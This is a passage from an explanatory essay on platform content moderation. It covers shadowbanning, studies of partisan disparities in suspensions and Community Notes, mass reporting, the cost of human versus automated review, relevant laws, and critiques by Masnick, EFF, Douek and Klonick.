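Suzor, West and colleagues argue for giving users more information about individual decisions, but they think helping people understand the whole system is a larger challenge. They want platforms to give academics, journalists and civil society groups access to large-scale data broken down in detail. A user who received a perfect notice would still learn only why their own post came down, not whether the platform removes more posts from their side than from the other.

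### Shadowbanning

A user knows something happened when a platform removes a post, but may notice only that fewer people respond when it reduces the post's reach. Suppose the prop maker's videos usually get 5,000 views, 4,500 of them from recommendations. The video with the replica pistol stays up, but the software keeps it out of recommendations, so it gets 500 views. A dull video might also get 500, so without a notice he can't tell a penalty from a lack of interest.

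Whether shadowbanning exists depends partly on the definition. According to Tech Policy Press, Reddit and Twitter have both defined it as making a user's posts invisible to everyone else. By that definition, nobody has shadowbanned the prop maker, because his followers can still see the video. Most people who complain of shadowbanning use a broader definition that would include his case. A company can therefore truthfully deny shadowbanning while reducing the reach of the user who complained.

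Cotter (2023) argues in *Shadowbanning is not a thing* that platforms can use their perceived authority over their own algorithms to make users doubt what they know and to undermine credible criticism, which she calls "black box gaslighting". This is a fair objection to a blanket denial of shadowbanning that rests on a narrow definition. But a user's theory can still be wrong, and a platform has to be able to say so.

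Some companies openly say that they reduce the reach of certain content. In *Do Not Recommend*, Gillespie (2022) names YouTube and Facebook as the platforms that have acknowledged this most clearly, under the label of "borderline content" policies. In *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, he observes that public debate about moderation has concentrated overwhelmingly on removal. Even when a company has announced such a policy, users may not know it has been applied to them unless the company tells them. TikTok does notify creators when a video is ineligible for its For You feed.

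Errors can also look like deliberate suppression. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* recounts two cases that the companies blamed on glitches. In 2018, Twitter's search bar briefly stopped autocompleting the usernames of several prominent Republicans, including Representatives Jim Jordan, Mark Meadows and Matt Gaetz. In 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's death, TikTok showed videos by Black Lives Matter activists far less often. The people affected had good reason to be suspicious, since each failure hit one political group at a sensitive time. But a fault in a rule or ranking signal often affects a whole group, because the software treats people as similar when they use the same hashtags or follow the same accounts.

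The suspicion does harm even when it is mistaken. The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* describes surveys and interviews with users of different races, genders and sexual orientations. Many who thought a platform had shadowbanned them felt frustrated and saw the platform more negatively. The findings agree with earlier research showing that platforms disproportionately moderate posts by marginalised users, particularly Black and transgender people.

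### Do platforms punish one political side more?

Conservatives in the United States can point to a real disparity. Mohsen Mosleh of the University of Oxford and four colleagues measured it in a study published in *Nature* in 2024. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* describes how they went about it:

1. They took random samples of 4,500 Twitter users who had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 in October 2020 and 4,500 who had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020.
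2. They scored the news sites that these users linked to, using trustworthiness ratings from a politically balanced, nationally representative sample of 970 Republicans and Democrats.
3. Nine months later, they checked which accounts Twitter had suspended.

Accounts that had shared the Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to have been suspended as accounts that had shared the Biden hashtag. But the Trump supporters had also shared more links to sites that the raters distrusted, with the median Trump supporter sharing four times as many as the median Biden supporter. Mosleh and his colleagues concluded that a difference in suspensions is not, by itself, evidence of political bias, since a neutral rule against misinformation would also have led to more suspensions of Trump supporters.

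Strikes can turn a modest difference in behaviour into a large difference in bans. Suppose a platform bans any account that collects five strikes in a year and makes no mistakes in enforcement. Supporters of the Green party break a rule once a year on average, and supporters of the Blue party twice. If violations are spread at random among each party's supporters, the platform will ban about 37 of every 10,000 Greens and 527 of every 10,000 Blues, a 14-fold difference. In reality a few heavy posters commit many of the violations, which would narrow the gap. Still, one can't infer much about bias from a ratio of bans without also knowing the platform's strike limit and how often each group breaks its rules.

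Conservatives shared more misinformation even when a politically balanced panel of ordinary people rated the content, and also when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings. These ratings matter because, if journalists and fact-checkers lean left and label what they dislike as misinformation, a study based on their judgements would find that conservatives share more of it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Social media users' actions rather than biased policies could drive differences* presents the result as a reason not to infer bias in either the policies or the definition of misinformation. Similar patterns appeared in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries.

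Other objections are harder to answer. The ratings apply to whole sites, so an accurate article on a distrusted site counts against the person who shared it. More importantly, the researchers did not know why Twitter suspended any given account. The nine months studied included the attack on the Capitol, and Twitter may have suspended many accounts for reasons other than sharing false news. The study therefore shows that a neutral policy could have produced a disparity, but not that Twitter's policy was neutral. Bias and a difference in behaviour could both have contributed.

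The choice of rules can also favour one side, even if the platform applies them evenly. Reason wrote that Democrats were surely more likely than Republicans to share dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016. A platform that policed claims about election results strictly after 2020 but not after 2016 would have treated the two parties unequally, even if it had applied the 2020 rule perfectly. Mosleh and his colleagues cautioned that the pattern may differ at other times and that people who share content online do not represent all voters.

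Two members of the *Nature* team took up the question of biased judges again in a study of Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users add corrections to other people's posts. X publishes a note only if users who usually disagree with one another both find it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024:

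| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Proposed notes that users rated helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Share of all helpful notes | 69.79% | 30.21% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats'. Republicans did not post more than Democrats, who still outnumbered them in a random sample of English tweets, although the gap had shrunk since Elon Musk bought the company.

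The 2.3 is the product of two ratios. Users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and each of those notes was 1.5 times as likely to be rated helpful. The number of proposals could partly reflect who volunteers, because Democrats who write notes tend to pick Republican posts. The helpfulness ratings are less vulnerable to this because they need agreement across political lines. Without the difference in proposals, a ratio of about 1.5 would remain. The team also had to infer each user's party, mostly from the accounts the user followed, and the overall ratio ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 when the team used only one method of inference.

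These results concern misinformation and don't explain why Black or transgender users lose posts more often. Wrongful removals may matter more in those cases, as with reclaimed slurs that software classifies as abuse. A platform would have to publish the share of removals that are correct for each group to show whether the gap comes from wrongful removals or from differences in what people post. If 90% are correct for every group, the gap mostly reflects what people post, but if 90% are correct for one group and 60% for another, the system treats the second group worse.

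### When suspicion is justified

Hidden reductions in reach are the simplest case. A user who suspects that a platform is showing a post to fewer people may be right, but without a notice, the user has no decision to appeal. Even then, the cause is probably an automated score rather than a hostile employee.

Other users do single people out when they organise mass reporting. Suppose a group reports 30 of Ana's harmless posts, and reviewers wrongly remove a harmless post 10% of the time. The chance that she loses at least one is 96%. The chance that she loses five or more, enough for a ban on a platform with a five-strike limit, is about 17%. If nobody had reported the posts, no reviewer would have looked at most of them.

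TikTok denies that mass reporting works, saying that a large number of reports neither leads to automatic removal nor makes removal more likely. Even if that is true of any single post, Ana is still exposed, because attackers gain by getting many of her posts reviewed, not by reporting one post many times. A platform could reduce the risk by ignoring reports from accounts that repeatedly report harmless posts, or by treating a sudden wave of reports against one person as a warning sign.

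Some cases are personal. Senior staff at Twitter discussed Donald Trump's account and the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden, and Meta treated accounts on its cross-check lists more gently than others. An ordinary user with a few hundred followers is very unlikely to get that kind of attention.

People may also have good reason to suspect the rules themselves if a company wrote them under political pressure. Calvert's *Declining Support for Policing Online Falsities Buttresses an Executive Order* (2025) describes pressure from both directions. In his executive order on ending federal censorship, Trump accused the Biden administration of pushing platforms to remove conservative content. Meta relaxed its rules shortly before Trump returned to office. According to Tech Policy Press' *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*, such pressure has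 also led companies like Meta to show less political content overall.

Governments can also press platforms through investigations. When the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into alleged censorship by technology companies, some researchers cited the *Nature* study in response, according to Tech Policy Press' *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*. The study is good evidence against the claim that unequal suspensions prove bias, but it doesn't show whether officials influenced a particular rule. That would take evidence such as emails, drafts and minutes. If officials did influence a rule, somebody targeted the kind of post it covers, even though nobody picked out an individual user's post.

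### Whom do people trust to decide?

Users who suspect the person behind a decision might prefer one made by software or a panel of experts. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 93 American Facebook users. Each saw four real posts on contentious subjects, along with a decision to remove or keep each one. The researchers assigned the decisions at random and attributed each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants learned only afterwards that the decisions were invented.

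Participants then rated each process on five questions, such as whether it could be trusted and whether Facebook should keep using it, for a total score of 5 to 25. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms, 1.7 higher than juries and one point higher than contractors, though the difference from contractors could have been due to chance. Scores for algorithms and contractors were not clearly different.

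At the end, participants compared the four directly:

| | Most trusted | Least trusted | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| User jury | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Half the participants thought algorithms were the most impartial moderators, but a third trusted them least. Contractors ranked lowest on both impartiality and trust, and about a quarter of participants expected them to apply their own beliefs and agenda. So a user who imagines that one reviewer removed their post may be quick to assume prejudice. Telling users that software made the decision might remove that suspicion, but many would then doubt that the software had interpreted the post correctly. Some participants accepted algorithms only under conditions such as human oversight.

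Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered more than who made it. This limits what a platform can gain from a better process, at least for disputed posts like the ones the team deliberately chose. The sample was small, and participants judged other people's posts. Someone whose own post was just removed would probably care even more about the outcome.

*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that asked a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans who should decide whether content is harmfully misleading. They rated expert panels as more legitimate than ordinary users or an algorithm, but rated lay panels higher when the panels were larger, politically balanced or able to discuss the content. At best, such panels could hear appeals or check samples of software's decisions.

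## Could a large platform moderate by hand?

No large platform can hire enough people to look at every post. It would need far fewer if software found suspicious posts and a person decided whether to remove each one. The table compares the two approaches, using TikTok's figures for the second quarter of 2026 and the removals inferred earlier for Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025.

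| Work that people would do | Items per day | Time per item | Reviewers employed | Wages per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch every TikTok upload | 464 million | 30 seconds | about 900,000 | about $32 billion |
| Confirm every removal by TikTok's software | 2 million | 2 minutes | about 16,000 | about $0.6 billion |
| Confirm every removal on Facebook and Instagram | 5.3 million | 2 minutes | about 41,000 | about $1.5 billion |

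The wages are based on $18 an hour, the lowest rate Facebook set for its American contract moderators in 2019. Many reviewers work in countries where pay is lower, but the figures leave out managers, offices and training. TikTok spent $2 billion on trust and safety in 2025, so confirming every automated removal would add more than a quarter to that budget, which is expensive but possible. The dispute over whether platforms need automation or choose it is therefore mostly about enforcement decisions, since nobody proposes to search billions of posts without software.

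### The case for necessity

The most common argument against moderating by hand is volume. *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, gives scale as the short answer to why platforms use AI, citing 500 million tweets a day. Without software, platforms would depend on user reports, as Facebook did in its early years. Users can only report posts they have seen, and members of a closed group that shares violent propaganda have little reason to report one another.

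Speed matters most when many people post the same thing at once. In March 2019 a gunman streamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. Only a few hundred users saw the original, but people copied and re-uploaded it, sometimes with watermarks or other edits. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach report in *Algorithmic content moderation* that users tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in the first 24 hours, about 17 times a second. Facebook added fingerprints of about 800 versions to the industry's shared bank, and its software blocked some 1.2 million copies before they appeared. Reviewers working from user reports could not have come close to that result, though about 300,000 copies still got through.

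Automation also spares people some of the worst material. ECNL (2025), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, calls human moderators vital for understanding context, but describes their work as costly, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful. If reviewers had to confirm every removal, they would repeatedly see known images of child abuse. Meta alone reported such material to NCMEC about 22,000 times a day in late 2025, and hash matching can settle most of these cases without human review. Classifiers help less, because people have to label the examples that train them. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the digital rights group EFF, York and McSherry (2026) point out that these labelers face much the same conditions as moderators.

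### Legal deadlines

Laws also push platforms towards automation, some more directly than others.

Under the EU's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, a national authority can order a service to remove a particular item within one hour. A company that persistently misses the deadline risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Authorities may not require a company to use automated tools. An employee can delete one post within an hour, so the rule mainly requires someone to be on duty at all times, which is harder for a small company than for Meta.

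The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Staff can handle individual requests in that time, but platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, which on a large platform practically requires matching software. The act shields platforms from legal claims over material they remove in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, so removing an image is safer than spending time examining the request.

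Britain goes furthest in asking companies to use software. Since March 2025, Ofcom's codes of practice under the Online Safety Act have called on certain services to use hash matching against child abuse images. These include large platforms where such images are a risk and high-risk file-sharing services of any size. A company may use other measures if it can show that they meet its legal duties. In 2025 Ofcom proposed extending hash matching to terrorist content and to intimate images shared without consent.

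Discussing earlier German and EU measures against hate speech, Gorwa and colleagues argued in 2020 that very short time limits in effect force platforms to detect content automatically. To that extent, legislators have made automation necessary. York and McSherry want lawmakers to avoid mandating automated moderation, explicitly or in effect. Their objection is strongest where context matters, as with terrorist footage that a news programme might also use, and weakest for child abuse images.

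### Masnick's impossibility theorem

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, thinks that nobody can moderate well at this scale. Masnick (2019), in *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem*, gives three reasons:

1. People whose posts a platform removes usually think the posts belonged there, so moderation always angers someone. Without moderation, spam and abuse take over, which angers others.
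2. Moderation depends on judgement calls about which people disagree. Masnick once had a conference of moderation specialists decide eight cases, and they did not all agree on any of them.
3. Even rare mistakes add up. If users upload 350 million photos to Facebook a day and the company handles 99.9% of them correctly, it still makes 350,000 mistakes a day, and a journalist can easily find some.

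Only the third reason depends on size, and it concerns the total number of mistakes, not the risk to any one user. If 350 separate sites each received a million photos a day and were just as accurate, they would also make 350,000 mistakes a day in total, though each site would attract less criticism. People disagree over hard cases whether a human reviewer or software decides them. The theorem therefore explains why large platforms never satisfy everyone, but it is not a reason to prefer software to human reviewers.

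Masnick says the impossibility of perfect moderation at scale is no reason to give up or stop trying to improve. McSherry (2026), in *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, agrees that perfection is impossible but argues that powerful platforms still have to get reasonably close, especially when voters need good information.

### The case for choice

Platforms are large partly because their owners wanted them to grow. *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (Gillespie, 2018) describes how Facebook's moderation changed as the site grew. Harvard students moderated it at first, as volunteers. Facebook made its first permanent hire for moderation in late 2005, after the backlog of complaints had reached the tens of thousands. In 2009, 150 of its 850 employees moderated posts one click at a time. As the company grew further, it turned to outside contractors.

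A large platform could instead have limited its growth to what it could moderate, for example by opening in a new country only after hiring enough reviewers who spoke the language. This would have kept many people off a service they wanted to use. But a company that chooses to grow faster than it can moderate can't fairly call the resulting workload unavoidable.

Money is part of that decision. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, note that automation saves platforms the cost of hiring reviewers, and that advertising-funded companies moderate partly to keep users and advertisers from leaving. They examined 439 million decisions that eight platforms reported to the EU over four months in 2023 and 2024. Most were automated. Manual decisions tended to take longer and more often applied only in particular countries rather than across the whole EU. This may be because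 human reviewers paid more attention to local circumstances, or because companies sent them the cases that depended on national law.

Gillespie objects to automation on principle. He writes that platforms should not leave decisions about offence to software, which may be incapable of making them, because these decisions depend on people's values and their revulsion at what is horrific. But he also describes reviewers who get only seconds per complaint and see posts without their context, which leaves little room for that kind of judgement. Replacing these reviewers with software may therefore lose less than his principle suggests. Giving them more time and information would bring their work closer to what he has in mind.

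Gorwa and colleagues worry that automation hides political decisions. Facebook said it found 99.6% of the terrorist propaganda it removed before users reported it, but at the time it published removal figures only for the Islamic State and al-Qaeda. Readers can't tell from the percentage who counts as a terrorist. Gorwa and colleagues compare this to email spam, where filters now work so well that hardly anyone asks what should count as spam. On this view, better software could make the problem worse, because people would stop arguing about the rules.

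But users couldn't see these decisions when people made them, either. For years, few users knew that reviewers existed, let alone what instructions they followed. It would help most if companies published their rules, thresholds and error rates, which they could do whether people or software make the decisions.

### What EFF now asks for

EFF changed its position as automation spread. In April 2020, a month into the pandemic, York and McSherry (2020) wrote in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable* that software could not replace having a person involved. They asked platforms to commit publicly to restoring and expanding human review after the crisis, and warned that emergency measures often outlast emergencies. By July 2026 they accepted that automated moderation was permanent, and they now ask under what conditions companies should use it.

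York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace*, set out eight conditions, including these:

- software should help human moderators, not replace them;
- companies should disclose when and how they use automation;
- companies should regularly audit their systems for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data;
- users should be able to appeal and add context, and a person should decide the appeal promptly.

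To show why audits matter, they cite documents leaked by Frances Haugen, which say that Meta's software for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the Arabic posts it deleted were acceptable, because deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have removed most ordinary posts in the language. The software's precision in Arabic would then be 23%, which an overall figure for all languages could easily hide.

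The EFF still does not favor automation and wants people to interpret context, but it no longer expects companies to return to moderating by hand. Companies are already far from leaving context to people, as language models handle about half of Meta's review requests. The EFF's demand that people decide appeals is much more realistic, because only a few thousand reviewers would be needed to handle all the complaints that EU users file.

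### Judging the system instead of the post

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks that arguing over individual posts is the wrong focus, whoever decides them. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), she argues that enforcement at this scale is a matter of probability and always involves error, so platforms have to choose which errors to prefer. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she describes moderation as "mass speech administration". She argues that more rights of appeal produce a show of accountability, because companies make the important decisions long before anyone appeals.

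Suppose software wrongly removes 100,000 posts a month and 3% of the affected users appeal. Even if they all win, 97,000 posts stay down. Changing the software to make 10% fewer mistakes would save 10,000 posts, more than three times as many as the appeals. On his blog Pluralistic (2022), the writer Cory Doctorow presents Douek's proposal as a way to improve moderation despite blunders such as blocking volunteer mask makers while enforcing a ban on mask advertisements.

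Douek's critics worry that individual users will lose their protection, since a lower average error rate does not help someone who has wrongly lost an account. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) agrees that appeals often come too late and offer too little. But she argues that individual cases are part of the system, and that treating the two as alternatives threatens protections that took years to win. She also objects to Douek's proposal that a government agency enforce measures such as annual moderation plans and audits. She argues that an agency with the power to define the "quality" of moderation would gain influence over what citizens may say, in the part of the process that outsiders see least. Companies could also learn to impress auditors without moderating better.

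The Colombian police cartoon supports both sides. Each of the 210 successful appeals restored one post while the software went on deleting others, which supports Douek's point. But the 98% success rate was a strong sign that the entry in the image bank was wrong, and Meta could have acted on it sooner. A platform that counts its overturned decisions by cause learns a good deal about systemic errors from individual complaints, while also restoring users' posts.

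### Volunteers

Reddit and Wikipedia rely on unpaid volunteers to moderate. This solves part of the staffing problem, because the number of moderators can grow with the number of communities. Volunteers also understand the context of posts in their own community. A moderator of a forum about film props, for example, would recognise a replica pistol at once.

Volunteers don't search everything by hand either. Gorwa and colleagues describe bots that enforced Wikipedia's rules and fought vandalism as the encyclopedia grew. Reddit's moderators use AutoModerator, a tool that applies rules they write. Wright (2022), in *Automated Platform Governance Through Visibility and Scale*, examines how this tool changes the moderators' work, whereas much other research covers only the accuracy of such software. Because the volunteers control the rules, AutoModerator comes close to the EFF's idea of software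 that helps human moderators.

A Techdirt article about 20 million bans on Wikipedia and the strain on its volunteers suggests that moderation can be too much work for them. Volunteer moderation also needs communities with a shared purpose. TikTok's main feed shows strangers' videos to strangers, and no group of users is responsible for any part of it.

### Notes written by users

Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X, leave the post up, so a mistaken note does less harm than a wrongful removal. The system needs no reviewers, but it handles few posts. In the study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, users proposed about 400 English-language notes a day, and other users rated about 9% of them helpful. That is about 36 notes a day, while X carried 500 million posts a day in all languages, according to the AEI.

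Notes are therefore useful for disputed claims in widely read posts, where a platform would otherwise have to decide what is true. They don't work against spam, and adding a correction to an intimate image doesn't help the person in it.

### Slowing the spread

A platform can reduce how far posts travel without judging what they say. In 2018 WhatsApp, which Meta owns, cut the number of times a user could forward a message from 20 to five. It later limited forwards of messages that people had already shared many times to one chat at a time. With groups of up to 256 people, the first change cut the number of people a user could forward a message to from about 5,100 to about 1,300. The second cut it to 255 per forward for widely shared messages.

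WhatsApp says some of the early measures cut forwarding by 25% worldwide. Gillespie, Aufderheide and colleagues (2020) caution in *Expanding the debate about content moderation* that outsiders cannot check this, because only WhatsApp has the data.

Limits like these work in every language and on encrypted messages, which the company can't read. They leave the number of posts almost unchanged, but violations reach fewer people before anyone acts, which eases the pressure to decide within minutes. They slow harmless messages, such as flood warnings, just as much. A company that earns money from activity has a reason to use them sparingly.

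### Smaller services

In a federated network such as Mastodon, many independently run servers exchange posts, and each sets its own rules. If TikTok's uploads were split among servers that each received 1,000 videos a day, there would be 464,000 servers, and watching everything on one of them would take a little over eight hours a day. One dedicated person could almost manage that, but the total work would be the same. It could even increase, because a post that spreads to 10,000 servers may need 10,000 separate decisions.

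Small services have other advantages. Members can choose a server whose rules they like, someone wrongly banned loses access to one server instead of a whole network, and an owner can stop accepting new members when the work becomes too much. But even a small service can be hard to moderate. Gillespie, Aufderheide and colleagues describe Fling, an app launched in 2014 that let people send photos to strangers. Men used it to harass women with sexual pictures, and a full-time team could not keep up. Apple removed Fling from its store, and the app never recovered.

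Small services also often lack good tools. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, a research group at the University of Massachusetts, writes that moderation algorithms have mostly been limited to large platforms, although startups and nonprofits are trying to make them more widely available. Osprey, the free rule engine that Bluesky uses, came from Discord, a large centralised platform. Decentralised services may therefore come to depend on software built for large platforms.

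### More reviewers

Hiring more reviewers improves decisions but does little to help a platform find posts that break its rules. The best evidence that reviewers improve decisions comes from YouTube, where the share of successful appeals rose from 25% to 50% when the company lost many of its reviewers in spring 2020. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that preventing 80% of users' exposure to hate speech would cost Twitter 7.9% of its revenue across eight languages, but their reviewers relied on software to rank the posts.

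If people had to confirm every removal, flagged posts would stay up, or stay hidden, until someone reviewed them. If nine in ten flagged posts broke the rules, reviewers might also start to approve the software's choices out of habit. A platform could test for this by mixing posts known to be harmless into the queue.

Reviewers prevent more mistakes where software is least accurate. In the hypothetical quarter used earlier to explain false positives, removals for violence, incitement and bullying made up 12 million, or 4%, of the total but accounted for 4 million of the 13 million mistakes. At two minutes each, about 1,000 full-time reviewers could check all 12 million. If they judged every case correctly, they would prevent almost a third of the platform's mistakes.
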